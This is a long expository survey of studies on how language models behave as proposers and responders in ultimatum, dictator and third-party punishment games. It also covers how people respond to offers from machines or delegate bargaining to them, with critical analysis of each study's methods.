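Offering more than half to avoid rejection earns the proposer more only if many responders would reject an even split. Offering $6 of $10 instead of $5 lowers what the proposer keeps from $5 to $4, so it pays only if fewer than 80% of responders would accept half. Offering $9 instead of $5 pays only if fewer than 20% would. Nearly everyone accepts half, including most models.

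Models sometimes misused game theory in the reasons they gave. They called the game zero-sum, although both players lose when an offer is rejected, or recommended tit-for-tat in a game played once. They also called a very generous split a Nash equilibrium. Araujo and Uhlig count this as a mistake, but such a split can be a Nash equilibrium, though not a subgame-perfect one if the players are selfish.

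Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the generosity comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. A model trained to be polite and helpful might give too much away. This is a conjecture, since they didn't compare the same model before and after such training. GPT-5 mini was also trained to follow people's instructions, yet it offers the least of the six models. In the abstract of a later version, Araujo and Uhlig emphasize caution more and write that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". As they had warned earlier, however, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its offer.

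Most of the six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The Mistral model dates from 2023 and the two Llamas from 2024, and every model except GPT-5 mini ran on an ordinary laptop. Their odder answers may be weak evidence about the systems companies now use to negotiate.

### Larger and more recent models

Extreme offers disappeared in *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026), a replication with five consumer products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, and the Flash and Pro versions of Gemini. Their average offers ranged from 30% to 47%, within the usual human range. All five offered 4 to 25 points more to a human responder and demanded 11 to 26 points more when they acted for a person. Their thresholds fell as the total grew, but the effect on their offers varied by model.

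Gu argues that training has led these models to behave as if they were human. A simpler explanation is that they learned from text about human bargaining, much of which reports that people refuse low offers. A proposer that has learned this should offer people more, whether or not it sees itself as human. Gu also argues that training on human feedback brought offers into the human range, while Araujo and Uhlig argue that the same kind of training pushed them above it. It could do either, depending on what the raters reward, and we could only find out by comparing models before and after that stage.

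The instructions matter as well. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models nearly the same instructions that Andersen's team had used in Indian villages, including the advice that the lowest offer earns the most. The totals to be split ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees. The villagers offered 19% on average. The researchers also told the models to answer as if they were human, and had them play the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse.

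| Proposer | Average offer | Offers more than it gives as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | no |
| GPT-4o | 34% | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | yes, except at the highest total |
| GPT-4 | 23% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | yes |
| Villagers in India | 19% | not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | no |

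A proposer who fears rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the sharing game, where the offer can't be rejected. Five of the ten models offered less, and Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models don't understand the strategic difference between the games. That may be too harsh, because the instructions for the ultimatum game contain a longer argument for a minimal offer, and a model that follows this argument would offer less there.

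DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one game over 20 rupees, it wrote that a rational responder would accept a single rupee, but that studies show people reject low offers, and it listed 4 or 5 rupees as possible offers. Its most common offer was still one rupee. Araujo and Uhlig's experiment used a smaller, distilled DeepSeek model, which offered a third of the total on average. The differences in model size and instructions could both have contributed to the gap.

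Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily lowered its share as the total rose. The instructions began by telling the models to respond as a human, and seven of the ten offered more when a second sentence told them to do so again. Most also offered less when told they had 493 rupees to begin with, a detail that made no significant difference to the villagers. Because repeating one instruction can raise the offers, results from a single set of instructions are weak evidence that a model is generous or selfish.

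### Assigned personalities

Researchers can also change a model's offers by giving it a character to play. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) gave 17 openly available models characters with five levels of selfishness, from someone who rarely harms others to someone who ruthlessly exploits them. The proposer chose between dividing €40 equally and keeping €32. At the lowest level of selfishness, the models chose the equal split 91% of the time, and at the highest, 17%. Among people sorted by a personality questionnaire, the figure fell from 90% to 34%. Selfishness made a larger difference among the models than among people, perhaps because the instructions described the character much more bluntly than a questionnaire score does.

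The same descriptions had much less effect on responders. When offered €8 out of €40, the models accepted 69% of the time at the lowest level of selfishness, 92% at the middle level and 75% at the highest. Their overall acceptance rate was 80%, compared with 81% for people, but this close match is misleading because five models accepted every time at every level, while one accepted only about 20% of the time. It is unclear how the models compare with people at each level, because Ferraz and colleagues describe selfish people in one place as more willing to accept the offer and in another as more likely to punish it.

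Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) used a lighter kind of role-play in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*. They told six models to be greedy, fair or selfless. In some games the model also had to reason about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions before it moved. Two fair players always agreed, almost always on the first offer. Greedy and selfless players usually picked strategies that suited their character, but the divisions were often less extreme than the researchers expected.

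Reasoning about the other player brought the models closer to what Yadav and colleagues call human norms. The researchers based these targets, such as a greedy proposer keeping at least 70%, on earlier experiments, not on the behaviour of people given the same instructions. Most of the benefit from reasoning disappeared in a further analysis that accounted for similarities between games, while the effects of the assigned characters largely remained. A refusal led to another round, up to a limit of five, so a player who refused early lost less than in the ordinary ultimatum game.

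### Measuring a model's dislike of inequality

If a model's choices were consistent, the two numbers in Fehr and Schmidt's formula could summarize them, with α measuring the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated both for Gemma-7B, an older and smaller relative of the Gemma model above. They had it divide totals of 2 to 10 in whole units and repeated each game 100 times.

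The model accepted practically any positive offer as responder and offered close to half as proposer. Its average offer stayed between 46% and 48% when it was told whether the players were men or women. Corazzini and colleagues estimate its aversion to having less than the other player (α) at about 0.45 and its aversion to having more (β) at about 0.54, so the model appears more averse to being ahead than to being behind. People usually show the reverse order, with α between 0.6 and 1.0 and β between 0.2 and 0.3 in the estimates that Corazzini and colleagues cite.

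The estimates of α and β are less reliable than the general picture. An α of 0.45 implies a threshold of about 24%, so the model should refuse 1 or 2 units out of 10. A player who accepts 1 out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125. With very small totals, a player who accepts everything could have a much higher α, because 1 unit out of 3 or 4 is already a third or a quarter of the total. The estimate of β relies on offers in a game where the responder can refuse, so a proposer who feels no guilt but fears rejection would also get a high β. The dictator game, where the responder cannot refuse, would have been a better test.

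### Punishing unfairness to someone else

Models that accept most low offers can still be very strict about unfairness between others. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with four models, GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In its game, one player divides 30 points with a second player, who has no say. A third player, who has 10 points, sees the division and can pay to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The price varies from 0 to 9 points.

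All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high. The price generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

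Punishing as a third party is a different decision from rejecting an offer. A responder who refuses gives up money to punish someone who treated her badly. The third player in Liu's game has lost nothing, since her 10 points don't depend on the division, and punishing may be free. Her choice doesn't change the second player's points either. A model could therefore accept poor offers to itself and punish people who make them to others without being inconsistent.

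Inequality aversion can't account for the harshest punishments. Suppose the split is 16–14 and punishing costs 5 points. If the third player does nothing, she has 10 points, 6 fewer than the first player and 4 fewer than the second. If she punishes, she has 5 points, 9 fewer than the second player and 5 more than the first. Fehr and Schmidt's theory averages these differences over the two other players, so her utility is 10 − 5α if she does nothing and 5 − 4.5α − 2.5β if she punishes. The theory therefore predicts that she'll punish only if α is above 10 + 5β, but the highest α they estimated for people was 4. A simple rule that any unequal split deserves punishment fits the models' choices better.

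Liu and colleagues attribute the punishment to something like emotion. They had each player rate how pleasant or unpleasant the division felt, and how strongly, before deciding whether to punish. Models that gave more negative ratings generally punished more. Asking for the ratings also increased punishment in both people and models, and the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. The question may have drawn the model's attention to the unfairness, or suggested that an angry answer was expected. Either would make the models look harsher than they would be in a game that didn't mention feelings.

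DeepSeek-R1 behaved very differently in the two experiments that used it. As a dictator in Polachek's version, it almost always gave the other player nothing, but in Liu's game it readily punished a player for keeping 16 points out of 30. In the instructions, Polachek had told it that giving the least would earn it the most, while Liu had asked how the division made it feel.

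## Whether a model's rejection shows a preference

A language model that refuses an offer of 20 points out of 100 may rank getting nothing above getting a poor share. It may also be repeating what people do in the many published accounts of this game, whether or not their reasons apply to a model. Or its refusal may not depend on the offer at all, in which case it would have been just as likely to refuse 50.

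Only the first of these is a preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference coherent if it ranks the alternatives in a stable order that doesn't depend on the wording or on how the researcher asks. People don't always meet this demanding standard. The Californian students' answers to a $2 offer, for example, depended on how many offers they saw.

A single refusal fits all three explanations, but changing how many points the responder gets for refusing can separate them. Suppose it gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder that wants as many points as possible should now refuse any offer below 40. One that copies how people play the ordinary game should still accept offers above about a third of the total. These two differ only on offers between about 30 and 40, since both refuse lower offers and accept higher ones. A responder that ignores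 the offer has no threshold, whether it gets 40 points or nothing for refusing.

### Twelve models and a refusal worth 40 points

Raad Bin Tareaf ran this test on twelve openly available models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. At first, each model played against a copy of itself, but seven of nine models never faced an offer in the range that matters. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same schedule of offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points), with twenty games at each. The models answered the whole schedule both when a refusal earned nothing and when it earned 40 points.

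In the table, a model's threshold is the highest offer it refuses. A responder that maximizes its points should have a threshold of 37 when refusing earns it 40.

| Threshold when a refusal pays 40 instead of nothing | Models |
|---|---|
| Where the payoffs require it | R1-Distill-7B |
| Higher than before | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Lower than before | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral-7B (50 to 45) |
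| Appears for the first time | Qwen3-32B (at 30) |
| Unchanged | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B |
| None | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.1-8B |

R1-Distill refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. It and the Qwen3 models were the only ones in the group trained to reason at length before answering, but Bin Tareaf switched this option off for the Qwen3 models. Running them again with it on would help show whether reasoning explains R1-Distill's refusals.

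Bin Tareaf counts R1-Distill as the only model that got the threshold right and says that Qwen2.5-7B moved only part of the way. This seems too strict, because accepting and rejecting an offer of exactly 40 both pay 40, so a threshold of 40 loses no money. Unless Qwen2.5-7B answered erratically on either side of its threshold, two models responded correctly to the new payoff.

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in all 540 games, whichever rule applied. It even took 10 points when refusing would have guaranteed it 40.

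Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. When refusing earned it 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorized threshold, because the cutoff is close to one third of the total, the level below which people are usually said to refuse. But a threshold memorized from published experiments should also have appeared in the ordinary game, which is the game those experiments describe.

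### Preferences for something other than points

Qwen3-32B's answers also fit a preference. Suppose its α is 0 and its β is 0.2 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, so it doesn't mind being behind but loses 0.2 units of utility for each point it is ahead. Such a player accepts every offer in the ordinary game. If a refusal gives it 40 points and the proposer nothing, refusing is worth 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32, so it refuses 30 and accepts 33, as Qwen3-32B did. Any β between 0.175 and 0.25 gives the same answers. Corazzini and colleagues also estimated a higher β than α for an older Gemma model.

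Even Qwen3-8B could have a preference, for the largest combined total. A player with that preference accepts every offer under both rules, because the players share 100 points if it accepts and at most 40 if it refuses. In the benchmark's other games, Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and gave all its points to a common fund, as such a player would. But its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points when Bin Tareaf asked it to reason step by step before answering, so if it had this preference, the preference wasn't stable.

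Qwen2.5-14B's answers are harder to explain by a preference. The model refused an offer of 33 when refusing paid nothing, but accepted 20 when refusing paid 40. These answers fit Fehr and Schmidt's formula only if β is about 2 or more, well above the formula's assumed limit of 1.

The wording of a game also affects some models more than it would if they had a stable preference. Qwen3-14B moved its threshold in the right direction when the payoffs changed, but its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points when the prompt listed the same two actions in the opposite order.

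### What an average conceals

An average rejection rate does not show most of these differences. When a refusal earns it 40 points, a responder that maximizes its points refuses six of the nine offers on the schedule (67%). A responder that ignores the offers and refuses two-thirds of the time at random has the same average.

Counting how often a model gives the higher-scoring answer doesn't show whether it is responding to the payoff. When a refusal earns 40, a model that refuses everything does at least as well as it would by accepting on seven of the nine offers, or 78%. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 refused almost everything even in the ordinary game, where every refusal lost them points. Someone who saw only their average when a refusal earned 40 might conclude that they were responding to the payoff.

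Average earnings don't separate the models well either. Over the whole schedule, the best possible strategy earns 41.7 points a game, refusing everything earns 40, and accepting everything earns 32.2. Qwen3-32B's pattern earns 40.6, about one point less than the best, because it gives the wrong answer at just two offers.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models separately whether they recognized each game from its instructions. Their answers didn't predict how they played. This is weak evidence against memorization, since a model could repeat a familiar pattern without being able to name the experiment it came from.

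All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the result for reasoning comes from just one of them. The much larger models that companies sell may respond to payoffs more reliably.

### Sad and disgusted models

Psychologists have found that people reject unfair offers more often when they are sad or disgusted. Tak and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models. To induce an emotion, they either told the model in the prompt to take on the feeling or added a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes.

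The models then responded to all 47 unfair whole-dollar divisions of totals from $5 to $15. Most models rejected more offers when the researchers induced sadness or disgust, but in one version of Olmo 3 the effects were weaker or went the other way.

Tak and colleagues caution that the ultimatum game is widely studied, so training text may describe how emotions affect it. A model trained on text saying that sad people reject more offers can reject more when told to be sad, without anything like a change in its preferences. This is more plausible given that models told to be even mildly afraid never chose to gamble, whatever the gamble paid. They appeared to reason about what a frightened person ought to do and then exaggerate it.

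Altering the model's activations produced more moderate effects in the gambling tasks. This method avoids giving the model an explicit instruction about its feelings, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because a pattern associated with sadness may also make the model more likely to produce what its training text says about sad people.

Their measure is also an average rejection rate, so it doesn't show whether the sad models had a higher threshold or refused more often at random. Tak and colleagues found that both methods made the models follow the rules of rational choice slightly less consistently in other tests. Some of the extra refusals could therefore come from weaker preferences rather than different ones. Models that reasoned before answering followed those rules more often than models that didn't, which fits R1-Distill's success with the 40-point refusal.

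### Changing offers and thresholds from inside

Two other research teams looked for the activations that influence a model's choices. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's activations into features. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts. Researchers can turn features up or down to see whether the model's answers change.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 divide $100 in the dictator game, using prompts that differed in a single word. The model gave away 49.1% on average with a prompt that described it as generous and 22.1% with one that described it as selfish. The researchers picked out 2,048 internal features that consistently differed between the two prompts.

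To test whether these features affected the choice, the researchers kept the "generous" prompt but gave some of the features the values they had under the "selfish" one. Changing 328 features that were relatively active in multi-step reasoning problems reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing a similar number of other features, chosen at random from the rest of the 2,048, reduced it by only 0.6 points.

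The researchers then combined the differences into a single adjustment and applied it when the prompt didn't call the model generous or selfish. In the ultimatum game, adjusting towards "generous" raised both the model's offers as proposer and the smallest offer it said it would accept as responder, while adjusting towards "selfish" lowered both.

A preference for equal shares explains the result better than generosity does, because it raises both offers and thresholds. Generosity would be an odd reason for a responder to demand more, since refusing a low offer takes money away from the proposer. But the adjustment may simply make the model more likely to answer with a number near 50. The prompts for both roles ask for an "amount given", and some of the features promote words such as "split" and "50".

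Zhang and colleagues applied the same adjustment to three arithmetic puzzles and found almost no effect, so the adjustment doesn't raise every number the model gives. But the puzzles had nothing to do with dividing money. A better test would use chips worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. A model that prefers equal payoffs should then move towards giving the responder 75 of 100 chips, while one that has only learned to say "half" should move towards 50.

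The minimum a model states may also be a poor guide to how it answers actual offers. Zhang's team asked for the minimum directly and got a number. When Bin Tareaf gave a Llama 3.1 model of the same size one offer at a time, where refusing was worth 40, it refused too rarely and irregularly to show any threshold.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tested responses to individual offers in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. The responder was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the total to be divided was 100 tokens. The model began accepting offers above about 30 tokens, whereas its stated minimum averaged 10% of the total in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. When prompted to be altruistic, it accepted offers as low as 10 tokens.

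Fan's team also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model is about to accept or refuse. They could set the threshold anywhere from about 30 to 60 by pushing the activations towards one answer or the other. Adding worked examples to the prompt also moved the threshold, to between about 10 and 40, depending on how many of the examples showed an acceptance.

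Fan and colleagues describe acceptance as high altruism and refusal as low altruism. Yet in Zhang's experiment, making the model more generous made it demand more. Accepting or refusing doesn't by itself show how altruistic a responder is. In the ordinary game, a selfish responder accepts 10 tokens because 10 is more than nothing, and an altruistic one may accept so that the proposer gets 90. If the responder got 40 tokens for refusing, the selfish one would refuse and the altruistic one might still accept. The probe may not measure altruism at all. It was trained to recognize acceptance, and because the model accepted larger offers more often, the probe could have learned to recognize large offers instead.

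Fan's team also used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that were most active during the game. These included economic trade-offs, game theory and the language of negotiation. A less prominent feature was associated with descriptions of research experiments and what participants do in them. The model may therefore have treated the prompt as a familiar kind of study, although an active feature doesn't necessarily affect the answer.

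These experiments show that researchers can change a model's offers and refusals by changing its activations, but not whether the model had a stable preference before anyone intervened. Being able to change its choices this easily isn't evidence against a preference either, since magnetic pulses to part of the brain also change which offers people accept.

### Reasons and predictions

Fan and colleagues argue that if a model is asked afterwards why it refused, its explanation tends to justify the refusal rather than reveal what caused it, because a language model writes each word based on the words before it.

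Reasoning that comes before the answer is better evidence, because it can affect what the model chooses. Tak and colleagues altered a model's activations while it was reasoning but not while it wrote its answer. Its choices between gambles changed in broadly the same way as when they altered the activations throughout. But a model doesn't always act on what it writes, as DeepSeek-R1's one-rupee offers showed.

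Someone bargaining with a model may not care why it rejects offers. If it always refuses 30 and accepts 33, a proposer can offer 33 without knowing whether the threshold reflects a preference or was memorized from an economics paper. The proposer loses the same amount from a refusal in either case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities also only represent consistent choices, whatever process produces them. On this view, a model that chooses consistently has a preference in the only sense needed to predict its choices.

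Two explanations can fit all the choices seen so far and still predict different choices when the payoffs change. Suppose refusing now gives Qwen3-32B 60 points instead of 40, and the proposer offers 40. If the model has memorized the human threshold, it accepts, because 40 is more than a third of the total. If it dislikes being ahead and its β is 0.2, refusing is worth 60 − 0.2 × 60 = 48, which is more than the 40 offered, so it refuses and the proposer gets nothing.

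## How people bargain with and through machines

A person who gets a poor offer from a machine may see less reason to refuse it than if another person had made it, because the machine won't feel the loss and its share may not go to anybody. But refusing might lead to better offers later if the machine learns from refusals. Experiments have had conflicting results on how people respond, and they differ in what participants know about the machine and who gets its money.

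### Poor offers from a machine

In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people rejected low offers from a computer less often than low offers from a person. They argued that a computer's low offer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions. This agrees with Blount's earlier finding that people accept smaller shares when a random device sets the split.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) cites three that agreed with Sanfey's and one, by Torta and colleagues, in which people rejected a computer's unfair offers more often than a person's. The paper's own two experiments found no significant difference.

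Eng and Yam (2026) report a series of experiments on punishing machines in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. According to Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, more than 6,000 people took part, and they gave up money to retaliate against unfair machines just as often as against unfair people.

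The difference came afterwards, when people in one of Eng and Yam's studies felt less strongly that justice had been done if they had punished a machine. Later studies replicated only some of the findings. Dolan adds that the sense of justice could be stronger if the machine responded to the punishment, for example by sounding hurt or promising fairer offers. People may therefore want some sign that the other side has understood the punishment. They don't seem to need one to refuse an offer, since in the impunity game about as many people refused when the proposer would never find out.

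In a 2026 study from University College Dublin, Suhas Vijayakumar, Yuna Yang and David DeFranza had a partner propose to keep 90 cents of a dollar and give the participant 10. Participants who believed the partner was an AI were significantly more likely to accept, according to a press release from BlueSky Education. The researchers caution that people may have been adjusting to a partner they saw as highly logical, in which case a very logical human might get the same response.

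A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily make a low offer more profitable than an equal split. If everyone accepts an equal split of a dollar, an AI's owner earns more on average by asking for 90 cents only if more than 5/9 of people (about 56%) agree. If acceptance rose from 30% to 45%, for example, the owner would still earn more by offering half.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes two experiments from 2025 in which people were less willing to accept low offers from AI. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, where a language model could decide for a person, responders raised the minimum they would accept when a language model made the offer, and they rejected unfair shares. Borthakur and colleagues found that people rejected an AI's low offers more often than a person's and reported more negative emotions after them,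 but rejected its high offers less often.

In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, also listed in the table, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues had people play against algorithms that imitated human behaviour, maximized their own gains or came with no explanation.

| Experiment | What the machine was | Response to its unfair offers, compared with a person's |
|---|---|---|
| Sanfey and colleagues, 2003 | Computer | More lenient |
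| Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2026 | AI | More lenient |
| Treiman and colleagues, 2023 | AI | No significant difference |
| Ozkes and colleagues | Several algorithms | Generally no difference |
| Eng and Yam, 2026 | Algorithms and other machines | Equally frequent punishment |
| Torta and colleagues, 2013 | Computer | Harsher |
| Dvorak and colleagues, 2025 | Language model | Harsher |
| Borthakur and colleagues, 2025 | AI | Harsher |

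Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that unfair offers from modern AI may provoke emotions that offers from a simple computer didn't. But the Dublin result is as recent as Eng and Yam's, so newer technology can't be the whole explanation.

### Who gets the machine's money

A machine has no use for money, so a responder's answer to its offer may depend on whether she thinks a person will receive the machine's share. Suppose the machine offers her 10 cents of a dollar. If a person gets the other 90 cents, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that she refuses if α, her dislike of being behind, is above 0.125. If nobody gets the 90 cents, she is behind no one and should accept whatever her α is.

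Ozkes and colleagues varied whether the algorithm's earnings went to a person, and found that people were more willing to give up higher payoffs when a person received the earnings. This is consistent with a concern about relative shares, but the experiment covered both proposers and responders. Their choices need separate explanations, because a proposer who raises his offer helps the person behind the algorithm, while a responder who refuses an offer hurts that person.

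Experimenters who compare human and machine proposers should therefore tell participants who will receive the money in each case. Otherwise, some participants may assume that a company keeps the machine's share, and others that nobody does. If participants accept more of the machine's offers, it could be because they blame machines less or because they see nobody to envy for getting more money.

People who refuse a machine's offer when nobody receives its share can't be trying to reduce inequality or punish a person. They may be angry, as responders in the impunity game seem to be, or they may think refusing will change what the machine does next.

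How experimenters present the human proposer also matters. Treiman and colleagues showed participants only an anonymous outline of a person, whereas one of the earlier studies had an actor sit across from the participant. Treiman and colleagues suggest that people may need to see or meet a partner before an unfair offer provokes the usual emotional reaction. If so, people may treat machines and humans alike in an anonymous online game because neither makes them very angry.

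Repeated play can also change the results. Borthakur's participants played a repeated game, where refusing a low offer may lead to better ones later if the AI adjusts its offers. Refusing has no such benefit in a game played only once. This may partly explain why some experiments find more rejections of AI offers and others find fewer.

Eng and Yam's result suggests that people's threats to punish a machine proposer are about as credible as their threats to punish a person. The Dublin result suggests that threats against machines are less credible, at least when a refusal costs the other side only 90 cents. In either case, a designer who expects people to accept any offer from a machine would be taking a risk, because even a weaker threat can make low offers unprofitable.

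### Letting a language model divide the money

A person can also ask a language model to make or answer offers for them. Niszczota and Antoniou studied whether people think different behaviour is appropriate for a model acting on someone's behalf. They ran two experiments on representative samples, one in the United Kingdom and one in the United States.

Participants rated how socially appropriate each possible action in the games was, without playing the games. They used a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to numbers from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). A participant could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer to a randomly chosen question. The method is meant to measure shared norms, because the bonus gives people a reason to consider others' opinions as well as their own.

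In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated all eleven whole-pound ways to divide £10 in the dictator game. For about half of them, the dictator was a person, and for the rest it was a language model to which a person had delegated the choice. The researchers expected participants to consider a larger gift most appropriate when the dictator was a model. They also expected participants to rate a model's choices lower than a person's in general, with the largest difference when the dictator kept more than half.

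People rated £5 each the most appropriate division in both cases, so the first prediction was wrong. The other two were correct. People rated eight of the eleven divisions, the gifts from £0 to £7, significantly lower when a model chose them. The largest difference was 0.21, for a gift of £4.

Even an equal split scored about 0.2 lower when it came from a model. The participants considered that split the best one available, so the division itself can't explain the lower score. Some of them may have disliked letting a machine make such a decision at all.

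The wording may also have lowered the ratings. Although the instructions said that a person had delegated the task, they described the model itself as receiving the £10 and keeping whatever it didn't give away. A participant who took this literally would see little point in the model keeping anything. That could explain why nearly twice as many people thought giving away the whole £10 was the most appropriate choice when the dictator was a model. The difference might be smaller if participants were told plainly that the person would receive the money.

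### Letting a language model refuse

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game with $10 to divide. About a third considered a person refusing another person's offer, a third considered a language model, acting for someone else, refusing a person's offer, and a third considered a person refusing a model's offer.

The researchers predicted that people would find it less appropriate for a model to refuse an offer than for a person to. They reasoned that people see machines as tools, which should serve human goals and leave punishment to moral agents. They also predicted that refusing an offer would seem more appropriate if a model had made it than if a person had, and that both effects would be strongest for offers below half.

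The table shows the estimated average ratings for six of the eleven offers.

| Offer out of $10 | Person refuses a person's offer | Model refuses a person's offer | Person refuses a model's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| $2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| $4 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| $5 | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| $8 | −0.56 | −0.54 | −0.41 |
| $10 | −0.58 | −0.59 | −0.41 |

People's ratings of how appropriate it was to refuse an offer didn't differ significantly between a model and a person refusing, either overall or for any single offer. In both cases they thought it somewhat appropriate to refuse $3 or less, had no clear view about $4, and thought it inappropriate to refuse half or more. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations at each offer, so they could have missed a smaller one. The ratings for refusing very low offers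 were slightly lower when a model refused.

The prediction about a model's offers was right overall but wrong about which offers would show a difference. People found it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model than from a person, and the only significant differences were for offers above half. The abstract's claim that it is more appropriate to reject offers from machines is therefore too broad. People still rated refusing $8 from a model as clearly inappropriate, at −0.41, compared with −0.56 for refusing it from a person.

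Niszczota and Antoniou think people object when a model gives away too much of the money belonging to the person it represents. If a model offers $8, that person keeps only $2. But refusing the offer would take away the $2 as well, so it wouldn't protect them. Perhaps participants thought such a generous offer must be a mistake, and found it more acceptable to cancel a mistaken deal than one a person had intended.

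These ratings measure approval, and people don't always do what they approve of. Participants in Dvorak's and Borthakur's studies made their own decisions and rejected unfair offers from AI more often, even though Niszczota and Antoniou's raters didn't consider this more appropriate.

### What delegation does to a threat

A responder who wants to commit to refusing any offer below $4 can instruct a language model to refuse such offers and let it respond for her. Her threat is credible if the proposer knows about the instruction and knows that she can't change it.

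The American ratings suggest that she wouldn't face much more disapproval for this than for refusing in person. The practical difficulty is convincing the proposer, who may suspect that the model will ask her before it refuses, or that she can overrule it afterwards. She should also give the model an exact minimum. If she only tells it to be fair, it has to choose its own threshold, which can change with the size of the total or the identity of the other player.

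People sometimes depart from game theory's recommendations when they make offers to a machine. Treiman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people offered more to an AI programmed to maximize profit than to one that acted at random. A selfish proposer should offer very little to either, because the profit-maximizing AI would accept any positive amount and the random one would be just as likely to accept a small offer as a large one. Perhaps people expect a profit-maximizing machine to reject low offers, in which case describing a responder that way could raise the offers it receives.

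Letting a model make the offer saves a proposer the trouble of deciding, but it could cost him money if people react as they did in Dvorak's experiment. Suppose a responder would accept $3 from a person but demands $4 from a model. Her threat to refuse $3 is then more credible when the proposer uses a model, and he has to offer another dollar or get nothing.

### Refusing in order to train an AI

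People may also refuse a poor offer so that a machine learns to make better ones. Treiman and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that their answers would train an AI.

In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

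The people training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than other participants did, but about as many offers of $4 to $6. Judging from the test statistics, the difference for unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Rejecting an offer cost them money, but not much, because the bonus was 5% of what a participant earned in one randomly chosen round. If every amount came up equally often, someone who refused all the unfair offers lost an average of only 5 cents.

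These participants had a selfish reason to refuse. The bonus in the later session would be 15%, so if the AI learned to offer $5 instead of $2, they could expect to gain 45 cents. Like a responder building a reputation, they may have given up a little money at first to get more later.

The second experiment added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more unfair offers than people who were told nothing about training. The gaps between the training groups and the untold group were larger than in the first experiment, at roughly 0.7 standard deviations for people training an AI for others and 0.6 for those training one for themselves. Both training groups also accepted fewer fair offers, apparently because they were less willing to take $4.

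Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want AI to be fair even when they won't benefit themselves. They also mention a less altruistic possibility, that participants hoped others would return the favour by training a fair AI for them. The webcam picture could also explain the result, because people often behave differently when they feel watched, and participants who weren't training an AI didn't see the picture. Showing it to everyone would have been a better test.

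The participants didn't know how the AI would learn either. If it tried to maximize its own earnings as proposer, their refusals would teach it that low offers are unprofitable. But if it copied their answers, it would learn to refuse low offers itself, which wouldn't help anyone who later received an offer from it. They were presumably guessing that a refusal would make it fairer.

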